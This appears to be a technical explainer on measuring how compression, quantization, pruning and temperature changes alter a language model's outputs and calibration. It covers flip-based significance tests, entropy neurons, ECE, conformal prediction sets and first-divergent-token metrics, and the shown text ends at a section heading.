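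Suppose both models are right about half the time on 10,000 questions and 10% of the answers flip between right and wrong. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of √(0.5/10,000), or 0.71 points. Only the flips contribute to the difference, so the correct standard error is √(0.1/10,000), or 0.32 points. A one-point loss is 1.4 standard errors in the first calculation, which could easily be chance, and 3.2 in the second, which is strong evidence of damage.

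McNemar's test (1947) uses only the flips. If the copy is as accurate as the original, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Out of 100 flips, 60 or more would then be losses about 2.8% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. The test therefore checks whether the direction f is below one half, with the volume as the sample size.

Kübler and colleagues applied a one-sided version to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 questions.

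| Change to the model | Answers flipped | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 1.31% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.71% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit KV cache and attention | 9.03% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | −1.73 points | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of answers, but only one was significantly worse, with roughly 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains. A rule that rejects any copy with more than 5% flips would have rejected both. That might be right for someone who needs the original's exact behaviour, since the FP8 version still changed one answer in twelve, but someone who cares only about accuracy would lose a good copy.

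Paired tests can also detect losses that a 99% recovery target permits. On Llama-3.3-70B, the 8-bit KV cache reduced accuracy from 57.15% to 56.87%, a recovery of 99.5% (p = 0.025). Statistical significance means only that the loss is unlikely to be due to chance, and a loss that small may not matter to a user. Running several tests also raises the risk of false alarms. Kübler and colleagues combine results across benchmarks in three ways and flag a copy if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time.

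Questions that never flip take compute to run but don't affect the test, so Kübler and colleagues tried removing them in advance. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, sampling at a temperature of 0.3, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of the questions but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit KV cache.

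## Changes that keep every rank: temperature, normalization and entropy

Change 1 of the running example moves 15% of the probability without any token flips. A decoding setting can cause changes like this, and so can components inside the network that act much like a temperature.

### Which changes keep the order

*Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) defines a function of the logits as intra order-preserving if, for every pair of tokens, the one with the higher logit still has the higher logit afterwards, and tied tokens stay tied. The paper also proves which continuous functions meet this definition. When the logits are sorted, such a function may stretch or shrink each gap between neighbours by any amount, as long as positive gaps stay positive and zero gaps stay zero. It may also move all the logits up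 or down together.

Keeping every rank at a single position is the same as applying one strictly increasing function to every logit there. The function may differ between positions. The simplest case is temperature, f(z) = z/T. Linear rules multiply the list of logits by a matrix and add a fixed list of numbers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature is the only linear rule that never changes the top-1 token, ignoring terms that add the same amount to every logit and so have no effect.

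Raising a single token's logit is therefore not a rank-preserving rule, although it may keep the order in a particular context. Adding 0.5 to A's logit changes no rank in P but puts A first in a context where it trails the leader by 0.3. Top-k and top-p sampling keep the top-1 token, but they also fail the strict definition because they tie all discarded tokens at zero.

A change that keeps every rank can be almost as large as a change can be. The top-1 token always has a probability of at least 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, because the leader cannot be below average. If the top-1 token is the same before and after, the two distributions overlap by at least 1/V, so

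TV ≤ 1 − 1/V

A change approaches this limit when the reference model gives nearly all the probability to one token and the altered model spreads it almost evenly while keeping the tokens in the same order. The limit is 0.8 for five tokens and about 0.99999 for Qwen's vocabulary of 152,000. Near the limit, top-1 agreement and rank correlation are still perfect, but text sampled from the altered model is close to random tokens.

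Entropy measures this kind of flattening directly:

H(P) = −Σ_v P(v) ln P(v)

In the running example, Change 1 raises entropy from 1.17 to 1.43 nats. Taking the exponential makes the numbers easier to interpret: P is as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens, and Change 1 makes that 4.2. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature always means higher entropy at a single position, unless all the logits are tied. Writing β for 1/T, the slope is

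dH/dβ = −β · Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the original logits under the tempered distribution. A variance is never negative, so entropy can only fall as β rises.

Mattei and Loureiro also show that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to P, as measured by KL(Q ‖ P). For Change 1, which raises the entropy of P to 1.43, that divergence is 0.1056 nats. Any other intervention that raises the entropy to the same value must therefore have a divergence of at least 0.1056 nats.

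### Greedy text stays the same

If an altered model ranks the tokens in the same order as the reference model in every context, greedy decoding from the same prompt produces the same text with both models. The proof is by induction. If the first t tokens match, both models have the same context and therefore the same top-1 token, so token t + 1 also matches. The end-of-text marker is itself a token, so both texts also stop at the same place.

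The proof's assumptions are stronger than necessary. The result holds as long as the top-1 token stays the same in every context that greedy decoding reaches, however much the flattening or sharpening varies from one position to the next.

It does assume exact arithmetic, because rounding the divided logits can turn a very small gap into a tie.

### The order of whole texts can change

A change that keeps the order of next tokens can still change the order of complete texts. In an example separate from P, a text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or C with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. After C, only one continuation is possible.

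| Text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then its likeliest continuation | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.692 × 0.667 = 0.46 |
| A, then either of the other two (each) | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.692 × 0.167 = 0.12 |
| C, then its only continuation | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.308 × 1 = 0.31 |

At temperature 1 the most probable text starts with C, and at temperature 0.5 it starts with A, although the next tokens keep the same order at both steps. Greedy decoding produces A and its most likely continuation at both temperatures, so it produces the most probable text at 0.5 but not at 1.

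A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows where the reversal comes from. Temperature T raises every token's probability to the power α = 1/T and then divides by a normalizer Z, the sum of those powers over the vocabulary. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole text x:

p(x)^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … )

The numerator keeps texts in their original order, but dividing by the normalizers can change that order because each normalizer depends on the tokens before it. In the example, where α is 2, the first normalizer is 0.52 for every text, while the second is 0.375 after A and 1 after C. Dividing by the second normalizer makes every text that starts with A about 2.7 times as probable relative to the one that starts with C.

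Someone could instead sharpen whole texts by raising each complete text's probability to the power α and normalizing once. The text starting with C would then have a probability of 0.54 and the best text starting with A would have 0.31, so these texts keep their order. But the first tokens change order, which is a token flip, because the first token is now C 54% of the time and A 46%.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are the same. They built a sampler that approximates whole-text sharpening by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft. With this sampler, models without reinforcement learning scored close to models trained with reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark, and sometimes beat them on other tasks.

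Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out exactly how far the two procedures differ. Take the odds of token a against token b under whole-text sharpening and divide them by the odds under an ordinary temperature. The result is

exp((1 − α)(H_α(a) − H_α(b)))

Here H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of the possible continuations after a. Rényi entropy is a variant of entropy that gives more weight to likely outcomes as α grows. In the example, it is 0.98 after A and 0 after C, so the ratio is exp(−0.98), or 0.375. Temperature gives A odds of 2.25 to 1, and multiplying by 0.375 gives 0.84 to 1, which matches 46% against 54%. The formula requires the probabilities of all possible continuations, and comparing next-token distributions at one position doesn't provide them.

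The reversal matters for any procedure that compares whole texts. Beam search, a decoding rule that keeps several partial texts and ranks them by total probability, can return a different text after a change in temperature. Qamar and colleagues scored the likelihood of each complete answer option in a multiple-choice test. The highest-scoring option in such a test can also change with temperature, so accuracy could change without a single token flip.

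Mattei and Loureiro point out that a higher temperature at every step may also lower the entropy of whole texts instead of raising it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or C with probability 0.1, and that 1,000 equally likely continuations follow A but only one follows C. The entropy over whole texts is 6.54 nats. At temperature 2, C's probability rises to 0.25. The continuations of A were already equally likely, so the higher temperature cannot spread them further, and the entropy over whole texts falls to 5.74 nats.

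### How normalization acts as a temperature

Most language models rescale the hidden state just before computing the logits. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each entry by one learned number and adds another. The logits are the inner products of the resulting vector h with the token vectors u_v.

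Suppose a component adds a vector to the hidden state, and this vector is perpendicular to every token vector. It doesn't change any logit directly, but it makes the hidden state longer, so σ increases and every logit shrinks by the same factor. If the hidden state had length 10 and the perpendicular addition has length 5, the new length is √125, or about 11.2. The effect is the same as a temperature of 1.12, apart from the learned bias that LayerNorm adds at the end.

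*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some neurons work this way. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number to the hidden state. Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer with large output vectors and very little direct effect on the logits, and Gurnee and colleagues had named them entropy neurons. The large vectors were puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a vector with no function should have shrunk.

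Stolfo and colleagues examined the unembedding matrix, which contains all the token vectors. In GPT-2 Small, it turns a hidden state of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. They used singular value decomposition to sort the directions of the hidden state by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. About a dozen directions had almost no influence on the logits, and the entropy neurons' output vectors lay almost entirely along these directions.

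To test the mechanism, they separated the effect that passes through the normalization from the effect that does not. For each neuron they replaced the activation n with its average n̄ over many texts, which changes the hidden state x to

x′ = x + (n̄ − n)w

where w is the neuron's output vector. They then measured the average absolute change in loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) in two ways. The total effect uses the value of σ that x′ produces. The direct effect keeps σ at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through normalization is

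1 − direct effect / total effect

If replacing a neuron's activation changes the loss by 0.010 in the first calculation and 0.002 in the second, normalization accounts for 80%.

The two calculations gave similar results for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. The indirect share of entropy neurons' effect was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, so most of the effect in those models must be direct.

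Some of these neurons make the model less confident where it tends to be overconfident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages repeated twice. The model predicts the second copy very confidently because it only has to continue the repetition. When they capped one entropy neuron at its average level in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss where the model is right and prevents very large losses where it is confidently wrong.

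### Real entropy neurons keep ranks only approximately

An entropy neuron would act as an exact temperature only if its output vector had no direct influence on any logit, but in practice it has a little. Another source of error is the learned bias that LayerNorm adds after dividing by σ. Its contribution to each logit does not shrink with the rest, so tokens with similar logits can swap ranks. RMSNorm, the variant that LLaMA uses, has no such bias.

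Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that the remaining effect is enough to change some answers. They gave models prompts containing a false statement (for example, that Kentucky's official language is Japanese), followed by the start of the same sentence. They recorded whether the greedy answer matched the false statement, the fact the model had learned, or neither. Then they set 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average activations.

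| Original answer | Changed type, entropy neurons | Changed type, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fact | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| False statement | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 3.6% | 0.5% |

An answer can change type only if at least one token flips. Most of the "neither" answers that changed moved towards the false statement, which suggests that the neurons normally suppress copying from the prompt. The effect is clear but small, and it is largest where the model presumably had no strong preference initially.

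Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights. However, that comparison covers only the weights, and the same neuron could still activate differently in the two models.

### Neurons that flatten by reordering

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered a kind of neuron that changes confidence without keeping the order. Token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If f(v) is the frequency of token v in the training text, the change is roughly

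δ_v = c · ln f(v)

with a positive or negative c that depends on the neuron's activation. In P, A leads B by 0.51. If B is ten times as common as A, B gains 2.30c on A, so any c above 0.22 puts B first.

These neurons move the next-token distribution towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context offers little help. Stolfo and colleagues isolated the neurons' effect in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, with a method like the one they used for normalization. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average, restored the part of the logits along the log-frequency direction, and checked how much of the change in loss disappeared.

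One of these neurons suppresses common tokens, yet this lowers the model's confidence and moves its distribution closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

An entropy neuron that causes almost no token flips can therefore raise entropy by the same amount as a token-frequency neuron that causes many. Counting flips would show a difference between the two neurons that measuring entropy would not.

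### Removing the normalization

If entropy neurons work through normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removes normalization from four sizes of GPT-2. It replaces σ with a fixed average in one normalization step at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement. GPT-2 Medium ended with a loss of 2.764 on held-out web text, compared with 2.739 for a control that received the same amount of further training but kept its normalization.

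They then replaced the activations of GPT-2 Medium's three strongest entropy neurons with their averages. In the original model, entropy fell by over 3% while the loss changed by only 0.1%. Both effects were smaller in the control. In the model without normalization, neither entropy nor loss changed, although the three neurons were still there and their output vectors still pointed in directions with almost no influence on the logits. The control shows that the extra training weakened these neurons somewhat, but only removing the normalization eliminated their effect on entropy and loss.

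A loss change of 0.1% is weak evidence that the ranks stayed the same, because changes at different positions can cancel in the average. Even a pure temperature change can leave the average loss almost unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro show that the slope of the loss with respect to β is proportional to the difference between the loss and the model's average entropy. When the two are about equal, a small change in temperature changes entropy noticeably and loss hardly at all. In the running example, a temperature of 1.1 raises entropy by 3.8% but raises the expected loss on tokens drawn from P by only 0.18%.

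Counting how often the top-1 token changes is a more direct test. Stolfo and colleagues measured the change in entropy and the share of changed top-1 tokens for each neuron in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B. They found a group of neurons that had large effects on entropy but changed very few top-1 tokens.

The pattern may not hold for every model. Baroni and colleagues report that the three neurons they tested in GPT-2 XL had the opposite effect on confidence from those in the smaller models. Stolfo and colleagues had already found that some entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small lower entropy instead of raising it.

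Researchers often estimate a component's contribution to the logits by holding σ fixed and multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix. Normalization makes this estimate inaccurate. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found an average error of 49% of the typical effect, compared with zero in the model without normalization. The estimate would also miss most of an entropy neuron's effect, because the neuron acts mainly by changing σ.

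### Equal entropy, different distributions

The sign of the entropy shift, H(Q) − H(P), shows whether a distribution has become flatter or sharper, while KL divergence and total variation show only that it has changed. But entropy reduces a whole distribution to one number and ignores which token has which probability. Four changes to P illustrate this.

| Change to P | A | B | C | D | E | Order kept? | Total variation | Entropy |
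|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.199 | 0.103 | 0.051 | Yes | 0.154 | 1.43 |
| Change 2 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | No | 0.110 | 1.19 |
| A and B exchange probabilities | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | No | 0.200 | 1.17 |
| Sharper top, heavier tail | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Yes | 0.160 | 1.17 |

P has an entropy of 1.17. Swapping the probabilities of A and B does not change the entropy, although it moves more probability than any of the other changes and ranks a different token first.

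The change in the last row is harder to detect. It keeps every rank and, to two decimal places, the entropy, so top-1 agreement, rank correlation and the entropy shift would not reveal it. But it moves 16% of the probability, slightly more than Change 1. Both A and the two least likely tokens become more likely, and the two increases have opposite effects on entropy, which cancel. No single temperature could produce this change, because it sharpens one part of the distribution and flattens another.

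Baroni and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 Small without normalization was more confident than the control. When they replaced the activations of three entropy neurons in the control, its entropy fell to about 2.785, the same as in the model without normalization. The two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%, so losing these neurons could not fully explain the extra confidence.

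Averaging over positions can hide changes as well. If an intervention raises entropy by 0.3 nats at half of the positions and lowers it by 0.3 at the other half, the average shift is zero. Averaging the absolute shifts avoids this, but no longer shows whether entropy rose or fell.

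## Calibration after quantization and pruning

A rank-preserving change leaves every answer unchanged, but it can make the model's confidence badly wrong. This matters for any system that acts on that confidence, for example by passing low-confidence answers to a person or a larger model.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence usually means the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. Calibration is measured against the correct answers rather than the reference model, which may itself be poorly calibrated, so it belongs with the capability metrics rather than the fidelity metrics.

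### ECE and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) · |acc_k − conf_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Answers in bin | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
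| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.11. This equals the model's mean confidence (81%) minus its accuracy (70%) because the model is overconfident in every bin. The result depends on the bins, and researchers choose them differently, so ECE values from different studies are not directly comparable.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the model in the table has an AUROC of 0.68.

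Two models can have the same ECE but different AUROCs. Replacing the three confidence values with 0.50, 0.60 and 0.84 brings ECE to zero and leaves AUROC at 0.68. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 also brings ECE to zero, but AUROC drops to 0.5. The first model is more useful because checking its 20 least confident answers will find 10 errors, while checking 20 answers from the second will find about six.

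All three models give the same 100 answers, so a rank-based comparison of their top choices would not distinguish them. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou et al., 2026) gives an example in which the original model assigns two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the quantized model assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. If the original is right on 51% of such questions, it is perfectly calibrated on them and the quantized model is overconfident by 44 percentage points.

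Deleting the top seven layers of Laya, the small decision model that Khan and Tiwari compressed, made it underconfident. The deletion changed 1.0% of its decisions, but mean confidence fell from 92% to 35% and ECE rose from 5.8% to 52.0%. Accuracy stayed at about 87%, so nearly all of the calibration error is uniform underconfidence.

### What one temperature can repair

Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It needs some held-out questions with known answers, and it picks the temperature that makes the correct answers most probable on average:

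T* = argmin_T −(1/N) Σ_i ln softmax(z_i / T)[y_i]

where z_i is the list of logits for question i and y_i is the correct answer. Like any change of temperature, this leaves every answer as it was, so accuracy and agreement with the reference model stay the same too.

This limitation makes temperature scaling a useful test of what an intervention did. In the running example, a temperature of 0.5 turns Change 1 back into P exactly. For Change 2, a temperature of about 1.01 brings the distribution closest to P, but the KL divergence is still 0.0305 nats because no temperature can put A back ahead of B. The damage that a single temperature repairs is mostly a change of scale, while the rest is usually a change in the relations between options.

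On questions with two options, temperature cannot change AUROC either, because confidence depends only on the margin, and dividing all the margins by the same number keeps them in order. With three or more options, temperature can change the order of the confidences, and therefore AUROC. For example, a question with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has slightly higher confidence than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but at a temperature of 0.5 their confidences become 0.51 and 0.63. On such tests, researchers should measure AUROC again after fitting the temperature.

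On familiar data, deleting Laya's top six layers did little more than rescale its logits. It changed 11 of 1,494 decisions but raised ECE from 5.9% to 39.2%. Rescaling the logits with a single temperature lowered ECE to 2.8%, or to 3.6% when Khan and Tiwari fitted the temperature without labels. The repaired model's ECE is lower than the original's only because the original did not get a new temperature.

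Temperature scaling worked less well on 273 questions whose twelve answer options never appeared in training. ECE on these questions was 14.8% when the temperature was fitted with labels and 7.1% when it was fitted without them, compared with 7.5% for the original model. Deleting the layers changed none of the answers to these questions, so a high ECE after temperature scaling does not prove that answers changed. The remaining error probably arose because the right temperature differs between kinds of question. On public benchmark questions, the same deletion changed 9.1% of the answers.

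A low ECE after temperature scaling does not prove that the damage is gone. In *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They pruned the input instead of the weights, keeping 64 of the 576 tokens that represent an image in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They tested it on POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in the picture. The pruning method FastV keeps the tokens that receive the most attention inside the language model, while CDPruner picks a varied set of tokens relevant to the question.

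| Version | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after its own temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 tokens | 87.0% | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.801 |
| FastV, 64 tokens | 71.1% | 0.214 | 0.041 | 0.674 |
| CDPruner, 64 tokens | 88.0% | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.819 |

After temperature scaling, FastV's accuracy is still 16 points lower than the unmodified model's, and its confidence is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE, however, is about the same as the unmodified model's before scaling, so the damage would look like a change in the scale of its confidence if judged by ECE alone.

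Tan and colleagues traced the errors to missing evidence. For 31% of the questions about objects that were present, FastV removed every token showing the object. Accuracy on those questions was 5%, with a mean confidence of 0.91. When the researchers swapped up to eight of the kept tokens for ones showing the object, accuracy rose to 64.6%. Swapping in the same number of other tokens had almost no effect.

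The lower AUROC reduces how many tokens pruning can save. Tan and colleagues built a system that first answers from 64 tokens and then, if confidence is low, answers again from all 576. They set the threshold so that they expected at most 2% of answers to differ from the unmodified model's. With CDPruner, the system processed 32% as many input tokens as the unmodified model, compared with 105% with FastV, partly because FastV changed more answers and partly because the model's confidence did not predict which ones.

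### Confidence in quantized language models

In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) applied 4-bit GPTQ to models from four families and tested them on six commonsense benchmarks. Calibration error tended to rise, most clearly for LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, where it rose by 4.1 points from an already high 37.8%. Confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure.

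They also found that quantization lowered the average probability of the correct answer on HellaSwag by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points in four models with about 7 billion parameters. Most of this drop probably comes from changed answers rather than lower confidence. These models give about 97% of the probability to whichever answer they choose, so the average probability of the correct answer nearly equals accuracy (56.8% and 56.9%, respectively, for the original LLaMA-7B). Confidence in the chosen answers barely changed, falling from 96.8% to 96.5% in LLaMA-7B. Temperature scaling could reduce the severe overconfidence of both the original and the quantized model.

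Yang, Hou and colleagues tested this kind of repair on a larger scale, with eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and nine benchmarks. In the 4-bit NF4 format, accuracy was lower than the original's in 85% of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, and ECE was higher in 67%. They then fitted one temperature for each combination. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, this lowered the average ECE of the NF4 copies from 1.5 points above the original models' to 5.0 points below it. The copies still chose a different option from the original on about 14% of the questions. Because the originals' confidence was not corrected in the same way, the lower ECE does not show that the copies had become more reliable than the originals.

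Improving a quantized copy's calibration can make it less similar to the original model. On the six tests, the original models had a mean confidence of about 80% and an accuracy of 72%, so a faithful copy would also be overconfident. Yang, Hou and colleagues also tried an adaptive form of temperature scaling on all their quantized copies. Agreement with the original stayed at 82.5%, but the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from it rose from 0.032 to 0.045. More flexible corrections, which adjust each option separately, can change answers. One of them raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but lowered agreement to 77.7%. An organisation that has tuned its thresholds to the original model may prefer the uncorrected copy, while one that needs well-calibrated probabilities would prefer the corrected copy.

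To prevent flips, Yang, Hou and colleagues tried different tuning text for GPTQ. (This text is called calibration data, although it has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities.) On SQuAD 2.0, where the model must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question, copies tuned on Wikipedia text agreed with the original on 74.5% of decisions. Agreement rose to 85.0% when three quarters of the tuning text consisted of questions on which the original was nearly undecided. On the six multiple-choice tests, the same mixture did slightly worse than randomly chosen task questions (81.8% agreement compared with 83.6%), so the best tuning text depends on which decisions the copy has to preserve.

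### Why ECE can improve as a model collapses

Khan and Tiwari set 90% of the weights in Laya's encoder, the main part of the network, to zero. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 22.9% and 78% of the decisions changed, but ECE improved from 5.8% to about 1.0%. The pruned model's confidence was nearly always low, and it roughly matched the model's low accuracy.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, observed the same effect in language models. They made 35 compressed versions of each of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and tested them on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions. They recalibrated each version on 20% of the questions using isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy that never slopes downward, and then measured ECE on the rest. ECE was lower than the original model's in 100 of the 105 versions, and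 some of the largest improvements were in versions that had lost almost all their knowledge.

Simple arithmetic explains this. In each bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence can't exceed the larger of the two, so

ECE ≤ accuracy + mean confidence

The 2-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 1.05% of the questions correctly. Recalibration brings its mean confidence close to 1%, so its ECE can be at most about 2%. The model is then well calibrated but still useless, because almost all its answers are wrong.

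Milder compression can keep ECE low and still produce errors that are hard to catch. The 4-bit GPTQ version of the same model missed 22.3% of the questions the original had answered correctly. Its median confidence in these new errors was between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how well known the subject was. Wu and colleagues describe this as staying confident in lost knowledge. It can be consistent with good calibration, because a calibrated model gets 40% of the answers it gives with 0.60 confidence wrong, and this group includes only wrong answers. But that confidence is high for a test on which the original model gets 26% right. A confidence threshold that removes most wrong answers would let many of these through.

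### Prediction sets

Another way to judge a compressed model is to ask how many answers it must offer to be reasonably sure of including the right one. Conformal prediction turns any classifier's probabilities into such a set. Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, use it to compare pruned models. The procedure gives each label y a score that is high when the label is improbable:

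s(x, y) = −ln p(y | x)

It then computes the score of the correct label for each of n held-out examples and sorts the scores. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 1,024 examples, that is the 923rd smallest score. For a new example, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold were 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10, the set for P would be A, B and C.

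If new examples come from the same source as the held-out ones, the prediction set will include the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. This holds for any model, however damaged, provided that nobody used the held-out examples to build or select it. A worse model needs larger sets to reach this coverage, so collapse can't improve the result as it can with ECE. Including each label at random with a probability of 0.9 would also give 90% coverage, with sets averaging 12.6 labels on a 14-label task.

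Prediction sets depend on both ranks and probabilities. Labels are added from most to least probable, so if the correct label ranks fifth, the set needs at least five labels to include it. Adjusting the temperature can change the size of each set but not this minimum.

Shihab and colleagues removed half the weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B with Wanda and with SparseGPT. They also tried a modified version of each method that tends to keep the weights to which the label scores are most sensitive. Coverage was between 90.0% and 90.2% throughout, so the average set sizes are comparable.

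| Task | Labels | Random sets | Wanda | Modified Wanda | SparseGPT | Modified SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 69.3 | 39.8 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 32.1 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 135.0 | 73.4 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 61.7 |

On DBpedia-14, which involves sorting texts into 14 categories, the sets from ordinary Wanda are only slightly smaller than random ones. The modification shrinks them by about a fifth but lowers accuracy from 31.0% to 29.5%, so it would be the better choice for producing a shortlist but not for producing a single answer. With SparseGPT, the modification improved both set size and accuracy.

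The gain with Wanda does not depend much on the sensitivity measure. Combining Wanda with an older score that also uses gradients from labelled examples gave sets averaging 9.2 labels on DBpedia-14, and Shihab and colleagues do not claim that the difference from 9.0 is statistically reliable. A variant that concentrates on labels close to the threshold reduced the average to 8.4 labels with Wanda and 7.8 with SparseGPT, but it was somewhat less accurate and required more computation.

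## Generated text and repeated sampling

The measures so far compare two models at one position or on one answer at a time. But users receive whole texts, and one different token changes the context for every token after it, so differences at individual positions generally do not add up to a measure of the whole text.

KL divergence is a partial exception. If the fixed text is sampled from the reference model, the expected KL divergences at each position add up to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token text. By Pinsker's inequality, at most 71% of the probability has then moved between texts.

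But this sum weights contexts by how often the reference model reaches them. Suppose the altered model makes Change 1 at the first position, writes nonsense after E, and matches the reference model after every other token. Text sampled from the reference model starts with E 1% of the time, so the nonsense has a weight of 1% in the average, but it appears in 5.1% of the texts that the altered model writes.

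### The first different token

Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, proposed two measures for compressed models. The original model writes a greedy continuation of a prompt, and the compressed model then processes that text under teacher forcing. The share of divergent tokens is the flip rate under another name. The first divergent token (FDT) is the number of tokens before the first flip:

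FDT = min{i : top-1 token of the compressed model at position i ≠ y_i} − 1

Here y_i is the i-th token of the continuation. Computing the FDT takes one pass over the text, and the result is the same whichever model generates the text, because the two greedy texts agree up to the first flip. If each position had an independent 2% chance of flipping, the average FDT would be 49.

Their argument against perplexity uses near-ties. Suppose the second-ranked token trails the first by less than δ at every position. Raising its logit by δ changes every top-1 token, yet the effect on perplexity can be as small as one likes. Perplexity on the original model's greedy text is a better guide. A token that is not the top-1 token has a probability of at most one half, so each flip adds at least ln 2 to the total loss, and over N tokens

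number of flips ≤ N · ln(perplexity) / ln 2

A perplexity of 1.05 on 100 tokens therefore allows at most seven flips.

Deiseroth and colleagues measured both quantities for quantized copies of Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text.

| Copy | Perplexity | Average FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.472 | – |
| 8-bit throughout (LLM.int8()) | 5.505 | 36.1 |
| 4-bit throughout (GPTQ) | 5.665 | 11.1 |
| 4-bit in 16 components chosen by perplexity | 5.511 | 45.0 |
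| 4-bit in 16 components chosen by FDT | 5.475 | 205.0 |

The 8-bit copy's perplexity is within 1% of the original's, but its greedy output differs from the original's after about 36 tokens. The copy in the last row has an advantage on FDT because the researchers selected its components by that measure, though it also has the lowest perplexity of the four copies. A weakness of FDT is that a synonym ends the count just as a wrong digit does, and text after the first difference doesn't affect the score.

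### Entropy rises as texts get longer

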